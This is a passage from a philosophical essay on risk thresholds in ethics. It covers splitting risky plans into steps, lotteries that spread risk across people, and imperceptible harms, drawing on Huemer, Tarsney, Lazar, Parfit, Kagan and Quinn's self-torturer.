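Lee-Stronach is less convinced that this can be done in a principled way. In a case based on later work by Jackson and Smith, one patient has three life-threatening conditions, and the doctor must choose a drug for each. If each drug has a 9% chance of harming her and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one harms her is 24.6%. Someone could stipulate that the treatment is one act or three, but Lee-Stronach thinks the choice would be ad hoc without an independent reason. Adding up the risks to one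 patient avoids that choice, but it requires a view about what makes someone the same person over time. If that depended on memory, as some philosophers have held, an agent could get around the limit by spacing the risks so far apart that the victim had forgotten the earlier ones.

### Choosing the victims by lot

Huemer's other objection is a case called War Options. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and t is 10%. Killing a non-combatant violates someone's rights, but killing an enemy combatant does not. Joe has three tactics, each of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it took.

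Joe can shoot the brother of the enemy leader, which will frighten the leader into surrendering. The brother has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can instead bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all innocent (a 10% chance) or all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent people.

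| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person or possible innocent | Chance of killing at least one innocent person | Expected number of innocent people killed | Per-person limit of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbids it |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 | Allows it |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 | Allows it |

Most people would rank the tactics in the table's order, with the shooting as the least bad. The per-person limit rules out the shooting absolutely and allows the other two if they do enough good, which they do by stipulation. If Joe could choose only between the brother and the city, he would have to destroy the city.

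We learn little about the per-person limit in particular from comparing the brother and the building. An ordinary per-action limit of 10% on the chance of any violation also forbids the shooting and allows the bombing. Any limit that does not depend on the number of victims will do the same when the risk from the shooting is just above the limit and the risk from the bombing is not.

The city case differs because an ordinary per-action limit forbids destroying the city. Joe is certain to kill a million innocent people, and he meets the per-person limit only because the computer divides the risk among ten million. This method splits the risk across people instead of steps, and it works for any limit above zero. If t were 1%, Joe would need 100 cities, and if it were 0.1%, he would need 1,000.

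A defender could try to block the lottery by applying the limit instead to the probability that a person is innocent, given that the act harms that person. When Joe shoots the brother, he is unsure whether the man is innocent, but when he destroys a city, he knows that everyone he kills is innocent and is unsure only who they will be. The new probability is 10.1% for the brother, 10% for the people in the building and 100% for the people in the cities, so the limit now forbids the missile. The two skiers still pass at 9% each.

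The new version of the limit can't apply to every kind of harm. A careful driver is very unlikely to hit a pedestrian, but if he does, the pedestrian is almost certainly innocent, so the limit would forbid driving. Its defender therefore has to apply it only to people whom the agent deliberately harms, which makes it a standard of proof for punishing or attacking someone.

Accidents and side effects then need a separate rule, and if that rule is a probability limit, a lottery can still get around it. For example, a factory owner has to release a lethal gas and lets a computer choose at random which of ten towns it will drift over. The owner doesn't want to harm anyone, so the standard of proof doesn't apply. If the rule for side effects is a 10% limit on the risk to each person, the owner may release the gas, knowing that it will kill everyone in one of the towns.

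## Can acts be judged one at a time, however many there are?

A defender of the per-action limit can deny that we need to add up the risks of separate acts. On this view, the judge may convict all 100 defendants, and the 59.5% chance of at least one wrongful conviction doesn't matter.

### Why the other acts might not matter

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, describes someone who leaves home on a Tuesday slightly worried that the gas is still on. Dougherty thinks that whether the person should go back and check depends only on today's trouble and today's risk, because going back takes the same trouble and removes the same risk whatever the person did last week or will do next week. He therefore rejects the view that skipping the check is fine once but not as a habit, which is based on the thought that someone who never checks will probably leave the gas on one day.

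This holds only if one act doesn't change the risk of the next. Dougherty contrasts the gas with a sinking ship, where someone is putting children into a fast but flimsy lifeboat. With one child aboard, the lifeboat has a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking, and each further child doubles that chance. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not, because the risk would rise to 1 in 25 million.

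In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu defends judging acts one at a time without relying on probabilities. If an act won't affect someone, or what the agent can do for that person later, then that person's fate is normally no reason for or against the act. Suppose you could make David Attenborough's lunch much tastier next Sunday by snapping your fingers. Nothing you do on Monday will affect his lunch or your ability to improve it, so his lunch gives you no reason to act one way rather than another that day. Similarly, tomorrow's defendant gives the judge no reason to acquit today's defendant.

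Dougherty also concludes that if all the saved trips together aren't worth the total risk, then no single saved trip is worth its own risk. The threshold view can't accept this, because it allows each conviction to be worth its risk even though all 100, treated as one act, would exceed the limit. The conclusion does hold on Huemer's weighing approach, where 100 equally risky convictions multiply both the good and the expected harm by 100. So the gas example mostly helps people who weigh risks, and they get the same answer whether or not they add the risks up. A defender of the threshold view needs some other reason for never treating the 100 convictions as one act.

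### Minimalism

Tarsney offers such a reason, based on an account of where the limit comes from. In his example, a ticket-holder may have promised to help a friend during the big game. If there was a promise, helping is the best thing the ticket-holder could do and going to the game is the worst. If there wasn't, the game is just more fun. When the probability of a promise is at least one half, helping stochastically dominates going to the game, meaning that it has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some levels. Tarsney argues that a rational agent never picks a dominated option, which sets a limit of one half in the simplest cases. That limit seems much too lax for punishing the innocent, but he leaves room for stricter limits on other grounds.

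The comparison works only between options that have a value in each possible situation, and Tarsney denies that a series of separate choices has such values. Under the principle he calls Minimalism, the limit applies only to simple options, those available in a single choice. A compound option combines simple options from several choices. It is right or wrong, if at all, only because of its parts and the ordinary logic of permission and obligation. In the case of the two skiers, the marksman ought to fire each shot, so he ought to fire both, and nobody has to compare the combined 17.2% risk of both shots with the limit t.

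Tarsney's reason is that the absolutist's refusal to trade one violation for several others also covers the agent's own later violations. If lying once were the only way out of a situation in which you would certainly tell five equally bad lies, he thinks you still must not lie. He infers that a prohibition applies separately to each choice, and so gives a series of choices no value of its own.

The same applies to risks. Suppose the judge can avoid 100 later convictions, each with a 0.9% risk, by convicting one defendant who has a 2% chance of being innocent. That would cut the risk of convicting at least one innocent person from 59.5% to 2%. But the single conviction is over the 1% limit, so Minimalism forbids it.

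It is less clear that the refusal to trade supports the rest of Minimalism. Someone can refuse to tell one lie even to avoid telling five, and still think it wrong to start a series of acts that will almost certainly include a lie. They can avoid the series without any violation by doing something else. So a prohibition could rule out both trades and some series of acts.

### How many choices is one movement?

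Minimalism needs a way to count choices, because the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers with a case called the Buttons of Wrongness. A mad ethicist has set up four buttons, and pressing one disables the rest. The red button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut. The green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation and donates it to the charity GiveDirectly. The yellow button does both, and the blue one does neither. You press only one button, but Tarsney thinks you make two choices, whether to lie and whether to steal. Likewise, shooting both skiers with one bullet carries out two choices, each with a 9% risk.

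Tarsney suggests counting one choice for each thing the agent can control independently. The marksman can decide whether the first skier dies and, separately, whether the second dies, so he has two choices. Tarsney admits he hasn't worked out how to count choices in general, and that the problem may be fatal to his view.

The suggestion has an awkward result if the marksman can only hit both skiers or neither. Shooting is then a single choice with a 17.2% risk, so the limit forbids it and twenty people die. If he could also have shot the skiers separately, the limit would have allowed him to fire the same bullet and save all twenty. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback. A limit on the risk to each person avoids it.

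### The Anti-Absolutist Sorites

Tarsney argues that every absolutist who tolerates some risk must accept a drawback at least this serious. His argument is a sorites, which moves from an acceptable claim to an unacceptable one in steps that each seem too small to matter. Each premise from P2 onwards is that if the previous act is permissible, so is the next.

| Premise | What it allows | Cost of denying it |
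| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | One agent takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person, to save ten people for certain | Almost every act is wrong, or the theory gives no guidance under uncertainty |
| P2 | 1,000 agents each do this separately, with independent risks to different people | Tarsney can think of no reasonable way to deny it |
| P3 | One agent does it 1,000 times in a lifetime, deliberating separately each time | One person may take a risk that another may not, only because the other has taken more risks before |
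| P4 | The agent does all 1,000 at once (Tarsney imagines an alien with 1,000 fingers on 1,000 buttons) | Timing decides what is right |
| P5 | The agent uses a master button that has the same effect as all 1,000 buttons | The number of physical movements decides |
| P6 | The agent presses the master button when there are no other buttons, so there is only one choice | The number of choices decides |
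| P7 | The agent presses it when exactly ten of the 1,000 targets are sure to be innocent | Killing ten for certain is wrong, but an act that kills ten on average, and perhaps 1,000, is not |
| P8 | The agent presses it knowing the names of the ten | The agent may kill innocent people only while avoiding finding out who they are |

Together, the premises imply that someone may kill ten innocent people with certainty to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. The chance of at least one innocent death is already about 99.996% at P2, but 1,000 agents share that risk. From P3 onwards, a single agent creates the entire risk.

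Other replies to the problem of uncertainty reject different steps of the argument. Zero risk tolerance implies that P1 is false. Hawley's rule counts firing both shots as one of the marksman's options, which implies that P4 is false. A 1% limit on the risk to each person is consistent with every step up to P7 but implies that P8 is false.

Tarsney denies P6. Denying P7 or P8 instead would mean distinguishing between versions of the button case that he thinks must be judged alike. His view that P6 is the least bad one to deny is more a judgment than an argument. But the number of choices changes at P6, so if prohibitions apply to one choice at a time, a difference should appear there.

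### Doing in steps what one may not do at once

Joe Horton has objected to theories that treat a series of acts so differently from its result. In one of his cases, which Wu retells, you walk down a corridor between two long rows of rooms. In each room on the left, someone has a headache. At each pair of rooms, you can press a button that cures the headache and gives the person in the room on the right one ticket in a lottery. There are as many tickets as rooms on the right, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. Each press adds a tiny risk, much like the risk of driving to fetch someone an aspirin, so each seems fine. But if you press every button, one person is certain to die, and the only benefit is that headaches are cured.

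Wu shows that the same problem arises without any risk. Suppose you should save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but a life rather than any number of fingers. On Monday you can save 2 lives or 40 arms, on Tuesday 80 arms or 1,600 fingers, and on Wednesday 3,200 fingers or 1 life. If you judge each day by itself, you save 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would save twice as many of each.

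Horton thinks it absurd that morality could require each of these choices and yet forbid someone to skip straight to the result. But he also finds a problem with judging the plan as a whole. If you have a weak heart and might die on Monday night, what you should do on Monday then depends on whether you will live to make the later choices. Wu points out that the two objections rest on conflicting assumptions. The first assumes that only the final result matters, and the second assumes that on Monday only the people affected by Monday's act matter. Wu therefore recommends deciding whether a case calls for judging the acts separately or together, after which the objection to that way of judging may lose its force. This is harder to accept when an agent could have achieved the result with a single act and took the steps only because that act was wrong.

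### Lazar's series of small risks

Minimalists never assess the total risk of a long series of acts, so that risk can't rule the series out. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar does assess whole series, and argues that some are still permissible.

Lazar starts from the judgment that it is wrong to let one person die to cure any number of headaches. But people drive to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, and they drive after taking painkillers for a headache, although rare side effects could make them lose control of the car. We plant trees beside highways for their looks, knowing that one of them will probably contribute to a fatal accident in the long run. Each risk is tiny, but over a large population someone will almost certainly die for a trivial benefit. Lazar thinks that common sense allows all this, and that forbidding it would again leave people unable to act, as a probability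 limit of zero would.

Dougherty had argued that these judgments are inconsistent. Suppose you can give a poisoned patient either an antidote that always works or one that also cures the patient's headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. If you may give the second antidote to one patient, you may give it to each of any number of patients. Over a long enough series, you will almost certainly let about one patient in every billion die to cure the headaches of the rest. Dougherty found no satisfactory solution.

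Lazar's solution depends on who has a claim to help. Roughly, a person has a claim unless they would have a duty to give up the help for the sake of the people on the other side. Someone with a headache has no claim against a person who would otherwise die, because anyone should put up with a headache to save a life. Lazar appeals to the total good only when claims don't settle the matter. He considers five ways of extending this idea to risk. In their names, "ex ante" refers to people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and "ex post" refers to the harms people may end up suffering.

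| Principle | How it treats risk | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | Multiplies the value of claims in each outcome by its probability | Enough small chances of a headache can outweigh an almost certain death |
| Ex ante | Compares the risks that individuals face | One person's 1 in 2 risk of death outranks any number of deaths spread thinly over others |
| Ex post | Compares the harms people might suffer, then discounts for probability | Forbids a long series whose single steps it allows |
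| Hybrid I | Compares each person's risk with the total expected harm to others | Allows the series, but may remove one person's 1 in 2 risk instead of preventing ten expected deaths |
| Hybrid II | Works like Hybrid I, but sets aside claims that the harms on the other side outweigh | Allows the series and prevents the ten expected deaths |

Lazar prefers the last principle, but both hybrids allow a long series of acts in the same way. Suppose you can either spare one person a 1 in 10,000 risk of death or spare ten million others a 9 in 10 risk each of a headache. The person at risk of death has no claim, because anyone should accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million headaches. The others do have claims, because nobody has to accept a probable headache to spare someone such a small risk of death. So you should prevent the headaches.

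If the choice is repeated 9,000 times with different people, the expected number of deaths is 0.9, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is 59.3%. The headache sufferers lose their claims, because anyone should put up with a headache to prevent 0.9 expected deaths. But each person at risk still faces only a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, so they have no claims either. The choice then depends on the total good, and preventing 81 billion headaches can outweigh 0.9 expected deaths. Lazar concludes that the agent reaches the same verdict whether she considers the choices one by one or as a sequence.

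That holds when each step prevents so many headaches that the person at risk never has a claim, but it can fail with fewer. Suppose people must accept a harm, and so have no claim against it, whenever this spares others at least ten times as much. Each step prevents three headaches, worth 1 unit each, and exposes one person to a risk worth 2 units. In a single choice everyone has a claim, and preventing the headaches is right because 3 units outweigh 2. In a series of five, the headache sufferers lose their claims because the risks add up to 10 units. The people at risk keep theirs because 15 headaches are less than ten times 2 units. So the series is wrong although every step in it is right. In a series of seven, the people at risk also lose their claims because there are 21 headaches, and the series is right again because it does more good in total.

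The hybrids also assume that many small risks to different people don't combine into one strong claim. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, defends this with a lottery that has 100 million tickets and kills whoever holds the winning one. If Ted holds 99 million tickets, you should stop the lottery rather than prevent any number of broken fingers. If the only entrant holds a single ticket, you may prevent 99 million broken fingers instead of stopping the lottery. If 99 million people enter with one ticket each, someone is as likely to die as when Ted held the tickets. But Francis argues that the other entrants can't make any one person's claim stronger, and nobody else in the lottery could have a stronger claim.

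Horton finds it bizarre to hold that a known person's life outweighs any number of headaches but that the life of a victim nobody can yet identify does not. Francis replies that the two cases seem different. Making in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution that, by a rough estimate, kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should give them up. The case for giving them up would be much stronger if making them instead killed several known people a year who had a rare allergy.

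### When the agent creates the steps

In the ordinary examples, the agent doesn't decide how to divide the risk, since defendants come before the court one by one and drivers make one trip at a time. But an agent that wants to carry out a forbidden plan can divide it into steps itself.

Lazar's hybrid principles allow an agent that considers one choice at a time to impose a 1 in 10,000 risk of death on the same man 9,000 times. The whole series gives him a 59.3% chance of dying, which no number of headaches could justify. Lazar says philosophers need a theory of how the rightness of an act and the rightness of its series affect each other. He thinks the rightness of the act sometimes depends on that of the series and sometimes the reverse is true, but the hybrid principles don't settle which applies to an agent that divided the series on purpose.

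In Tarsney's P3, the agent deliberates separately about each act. But an agent that splits a plan on purpose deliberates once, about the whole plan. Under minimalism, the acts still seem to count as separate choices because the agent can stop after any of them, so it doesn't matter why the agent split the plan.

Under minimalism, an agent can even make a forbidden act permissible by giving itself more choices. Under a 1% limit, an agent that has only the master button may not press it. But it could first wire up 1,000 separate switches, one for each target, since the wiring itself harms nobody. Flipping any one switch carries a 1% risk, which is within the limit. The agent may then flip all of them or press the master button.

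## Do contributions too small to notice count morally?

Each of those 1,000 switches carries a small chance of a great harm. Since the 1970s, philosophers have also argued about plans in which each step is certain to have an effect, but one too small for anyone to notice. This debate bears on splitting because many people treat the point at which an effect becomes noticeable as a limit. They think an effect below that limit doesn't count, so an agent who stays below it at every step does nothing wrong.

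### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover set out the problem in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In a village, 100 people sit down to lunch, with 100 beans on each plate. One week, 100 bandits arrive and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before, but nobody can feel the difference that one bean makes. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

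Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, describes Glover's answer, the Principle of Divisibility. When a noticeable harm takes many acts, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. The bandits eat 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch, as in the first week.

Crediting each contributor with an equal share of the total doesn't always work. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) treats it as the first of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". Suppose rising water has trapped 100 miners, and four people can lift them out by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins in, each person's equal share is 20 lives, which looks better than going elsewhere and saving ten people. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, ten people die who could have been saved. The bandits'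 case avoids this problem because every bean that a bandit eats is one that a villager goes without.

### Parfit's other mistakes

The other four mistakes are all relevant to splitting. The second is to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose X and Y shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. X and Y can each truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

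Parfit defines the set in this principle as the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire isn't in the group because X and Y alone could have prevented the death.

That condition limits the principle's use against splitting. Suppose the judge convicts 100 defendants and one of them is innocent. The smallest set of acts that harmed him contains only his own conviction. The other 99 convictions did nothing to him, so the principle gives us no reason to condemn them. It is better suited to plans whose steps combine to cause one harm, as the thefts of bolts from the bridge do. To cover the courtroom case, the principle would have to extend to sets of acts that are together too *likely* to harm people, but Tarsney's Minimalism rules out that extension.

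The third mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each of the many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, every day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. The engineers would ignore all of these chances, and before long there would be a catastrophe. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 such components, the engineers would run the risk a million times in ten days. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 63%.

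Parfit's remedy is to multiply each chance, however small, by what is at stake. He applies this to voting. On one estimate, a vote in a large, closely contested state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit to one American, which could easily be worth the trouble of voting.

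A defender of the threshold view can set a per-action limit and avoid the engineers' mistake by weighing risks below t instead of treating them as zero. But if each step does enough good, the view still permits every step of a plan that is almost certain to end in a violation.

The last two mistakes are to ignore effects on other people because the effects are very small, or because nobody could notice them. Parfit illustrates the second with a case he calls the Bad Old Days, in which 1,000 torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain. Every day, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's instrument 1,000 times. The victim can't feel the difference any one turn makes, but by the end of the day he is in severe pain.

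The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 instruments. Every victim still gets 1,000 turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers.

Under the old method, a single torturer already splits the harm across turns of a switch. If effects that nobody can notice never made an act wrong, he could torture one victim all day without ever acting wrongly. Parfit finds this absurd, and he thinks the Harmless Torturers, who now divide the harm across victims as well as across turns of a switch, act just as wrongly as they did before.

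### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

Parfit tests this with a case about relieving pain. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, desperately thirsty, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Suppose that 100 people have already poured in their water, and that from then on no man could notice another thousandth of a pint.

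If pain can't get better or worse without the sufferer noticing, each pint from the 101st to the 1,000th leaves each man's thirst at least as bad as it was before. Suppose also that "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C. It follows that drinking a whole pint is no better than drinking a tenth of one. That conclusion is plainly false, so we have to give up either the assumption that pain can't change unnoticed or the assumption that "at least as bad as" is transitive.

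Parfit rejects the claim that a person's pain can't get worse without the person noticing. He thinks one pain is worse than another, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more, and that people can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. Someone who gives up transitivity instead has to accept that many acts can together make a person's pain much worse even though none of them makes it worse at all. Either way, we can't excuse an act just because nobody could notice its effects.

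There are two explanations of what the Harmless Torturers do wrong. One is that each adds a little pain to each of 1,000 victims, which adds up to a great deal. The other is that each belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering and know it.

The two explanations differ when only one torturer acts. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns would produce. The torturer presses the button once, which has the same effect as the 501st turn on an ordinary day. Parfit was inclined to think this act wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, so he relied in his book on the explanation about groups, which doesn't imply that a torturer acting alone does wrong.

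Parfit changed his mind four years later. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he concludes that we never need to appeal to what groups do. One of his reasons comes from a case in which a torturer's visiting nephew wants to try the machines. They are already half primed, and his uncle says lightning did this. If so, the nephew would be acting alone, but if other torturers primed them that morning, he would be joining a group. The victims would suffer the same either way, and Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button is also the same.

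He also argues that the appeal to groups depends on the explanation it was meant to replace. To say who belongs to a harmful group, we often have to identify the people whose acts have real but unnoticeable effects. If those effects are real, we can object to them directly.

The draft recommends correcting our feelings about thinly spread effects by imagining the same total harm falling on one person. Parfit calls the spread and concentrated cases a Glover Pair, after Glover's example of the beans, and holds that they are morally equivalent if the total harm is the same and no less fairly distributed.

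On this later view, we can judge acts by their consequences one at a time without missing anything, as long as we count every small effect at its true size. This supports Dougherty's reasoning about the gas more than it supports a per-action limit, which treats a risk just under t very differently from one just over it.

### Does some contribution have to be a trigger?

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) accepts neither of Parfit's explanations. He finds it hard to take seriously the idea that a pain can get worse without feeling worse. He also thinks that belonging to a harmful group doesn't show that one's own act had bad results. He instead denies that every contribution is unnoticeable.

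He begins with people who buy factory-farmed chickens. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 doesn't react to most purchases, but about one purchase in 25 leads him to order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many other people are buying therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens. The expected suffering is the same as if the shopper were sure to affect one chicken.

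Kagan then argues that pain must work in a similar way. Imagine a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each under a different person's control. With every switch off, the victim tells anyone who asks that he isn't in pain. If no switch makes a difference to how he feels, his answer must stay the same as each one is turned on, so he would still deny being in pain with all 1,000 on. But by then he is in agony, so at least one switch must change how he feels.

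One objection is that the victim can't tell any two neighbouring settings apart. Kagan replies that people easily overlook small differences. The victim might report mild discomfort 10 times in 100 at one setting and 11 times at the next. Or he might notice no difference between settings 66 and 67 when he compares them directly, but find that 67 feels different from having the machine off and 66 doesn't.

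Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that there may be no trigger. The victim's answers have to change somewhere, but the word "pain" is vague, and a person might hesitate at one setting and not at the next even though the two feel the same. James Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, considers Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons.

Richard Chappell defends a view closer to Kagan's in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He thinks philosophers have misdescribed these cases. In his view, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and the expected harm is about the same either way.

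Simple arithmetic supports Chappell. As with the stolen bolts, the effects of the single steps must add up to the whole difference between the first state and the last. That difference is large here, so the switches can't all add nothing, and on average each adds a thousandth of the total. The argument assumes only that the victim's condition is bad to some definite degree at every setting. Anyone who thinks that no single switch makes things worse has to deny that assumption, and I think the dispute between Kagan and Nefsky is largely about whether it can be denied.

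Other critics accept that there are triggers but doubt that an agent can learn much from the average. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the appeal by Kagan, Parfit and others to expected consequences. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky takes up Budolfson's point about buffers in supply chains. A shopper who learns that there is a lot of slack between the shop and the farm may be nearly sure that one purchase is nowhere near a trigger.

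Kagan grants a version of this. A shopper who knows that exactly 66 other people will each buy a chicken, and that orders increase only when the number sold reaches a multiple of 25, can buy the 67th chicken without affecting any chickens.

Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, also thinks the wrong involves risk. An act may have no noticeable effect when we hold everyone else's acts fixed, but still have one in combination with them. He thinks people act wrongly when they ignore the risk of such a combined effect.

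The answer matters to anyone who relies on a per-action limit. Suppose a rule forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of making an innocent person's pain worse, and one torturer controls all 1,000 switches.

| What the switches do | Chance that flipping the first switch makes the pain worse | Verdict of the 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every switch makes the pain slightly worse | 100% | Forbids it |
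| Exactly one switch makes the pain worse, and nobody knows which | 0.1% | Allows it |
| No single switch makes the pain worse, but 1,000 together do | 0% | Allows it |

If Parfit is right that pain can get worse unnoticed, the limit forbids even the first switch. If there are triggers, the result depends on how many. With more than ten at unknown places, the first switch has a more than 1% chance of making the pain worse, so the limit forbids it too. With only one, the torturer can flip most of the switches, even if he learns after each whether the pain has got worse. As with the prisoners in the yard, each harmless switch raises the chance for the next one, but that chance doesn't exceed 1% until the 902nd. The 901 switches he can flip before then carry a combined 90.1% risk of making the pain worse.

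Kagan's argument therefore helps people who multiply harms by their probabilities much more than it helps people who use a per-action probability limit. It replaces an unnoticeable harm with a small probability of harm, and such a limit allows small probabilities.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a person who harms himself, rather than someone else, through steps too small to notice, with no other agents and almost no uncertainty.

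The self-torturer agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are excruciating. Each week he can try out the settings freely, so he knows what they are like. He then either stays where he is or moves up one setting and receives $10,000. He can never move back down.

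At setting 0, he prefers to move to 1, because the two settings feel the same and moving pays $10,000. The same reasoning applies at every later setting, so he prefers each setting to the one before it. But if he keeps moving up, he ends up at setting 1,000 with $10 million, in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and won't make us look any fatter, but a great many bites will.

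His own solution was that the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point at the start and stick to it. Chrisoula Andreou explains in *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* why this conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice. Suppose he has decided to stop at setting 25. When he gets there, he would rather stop at 26, and he still can. Under the standard theory, it is irrational for him to pass up an available option that he prefers, all things considered.

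Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), object to Quinn's kind of solution. If the self-torturer planned to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead, he has more money and his pain is still acceptable, so it is hard to see what was irrational about going on. Michael Bratman has argued that someone who abandons the plan at 25 should expect to continue to the highest setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before then, since the highest setting is plainly unacceptable.

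They think the mistake is to assume that every failure of rationality must show up in a single choice. Suppose you are writing a book. You have to work on it many times, but not at any particular moment, because you could always read one more newspaper article and still finish. If you reasoned that way every time, you would never write the book. They call an aim like this a *vague project*, because no exact amount of work completes it.

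A vague project requires you to do enough over the whole period, and at many moments along the way it permits you to work on it even if, considering that moment alone, you would rather do something else. If you need to buy milk and pass seven shops on the way home, you have to stop at the seventh if you didn't stop at the first six, but a vague project has no moment when you have to act because it is your last chance.

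The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live relatively free of pain. The second permits him to stop at any of a range of settings, even though he would gain by moving up one more. To pursue both projects, he must stop somewhere acceptable. If he ends up in agony, he acted irrationally over the whole series, although no single step was irrational.

This account also explains why he should accept a one-off offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the device's middle settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his pain worse by an amount he can't detect. It seems obvious that Barry may accept, wherever we think the self-torturer should stop.

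Chappell rejects vague projects in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016). He thinks our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, so a little less pain is always a little better. If so, the arithmetic from the torture machine applies here too. Suppose the self-torturer receives $100,000 a step and wouldn't accept the top setting even for the full $100 million. The harms of the 1,000 steps then add up to more than the payments are worth to him, so at least one step isn't worth its payment. Someone in exactly that position should refuse that step even if it were the only one offered.

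Refusing may be less strange than it seems in Barry's case, since the extra pain might last for the rest of his life. But refusing implies that a difference Barry could never feel can matter more to him than $100,000, and people who deny unnoticeable harms won't accept that.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson objects instead that Tenenbaum and Raffman haven't shown that the self-torturer's problem is more than a version of the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. If vague projects only produce versions of that puzzle, they give us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution and the one based on planning incomplete.

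### Adding up chances and adding up pains

Tenenbaum and Raffman use smoking to distinguish two ways small steps can lead to disaster. On one hypothesis, each cigarette does a little damage to the lungs, and the damage builds up until cancer is almost certain. On the other, each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer, and otherwise does nothing.

If the damage builds up, a smoker can look for the point at which the next cigarette's expected harm outweighs its value. If each cigarette instead carries an independent chance of harm, there is no such point, because every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same small risk. On the standard theory, someone with stable preferences should therefore smoke either all of them or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to believe, because it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.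 Dougherty's reasoning about the gas supports the opposite view.

Both sides agree, however, that any number of cigarettes carries a definite total risk, and that the union bound limits this total to the sum of the individual risks, whether or not they are independent. The disagreement about a probability limit is over whether an agent should be accountable for that total.

When the limit is one of perception, people disagree about whether the steps have a total at all. Setting 0 feels like setting 1, and 1 feels like 2, but 0 doesn't feel like 1,000. If a scale gave every two neighbouring settings the same number, it would have to give 0 and 1,000 the same number too. So before we can add up the steps, we have to accept either that settings can differ in badness while feeling the same or that some neighbouring settings do feel different. Parfit thought it was plausible but false that a benefit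 nobody can perceive is no benefit, whereas he didn't think it was even plausible that a very small chance is no chance.

The difference affects how someone could write a stricter rule. Limiting each of 100 acts to a 0.01% risk keeps the total risk to 1%. But we can't limit each act to a hundredth of the smallest noticeable pain unless pains that small have sizes. A rule could limit the electric current instead, because current adds up whatever the victim feels. Whoever wrote the rule would then have to decide how much current is too much, and could base that on the pain the whole series causes.

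## Should the limit cover a whole course of action?

Because chances have a definite total, a rule can limit the risk of a whole course of action as well as the risk of each act. A whole-course limit forbids any sequence of acts whose total risk of a violation exceeds t. Huemer considers it as a way to free the threshold view from contradiction. If acts A and B each carry a risk slightly below t, an agent may do either one but not both, because together they would exceed the limit. Hawley's rule already works like this for options available at the same moment. A whole-course limit also covers acts that are days or years apart, so an agent has to judge each act together with what it has already done and what it will do later.

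### A million trials

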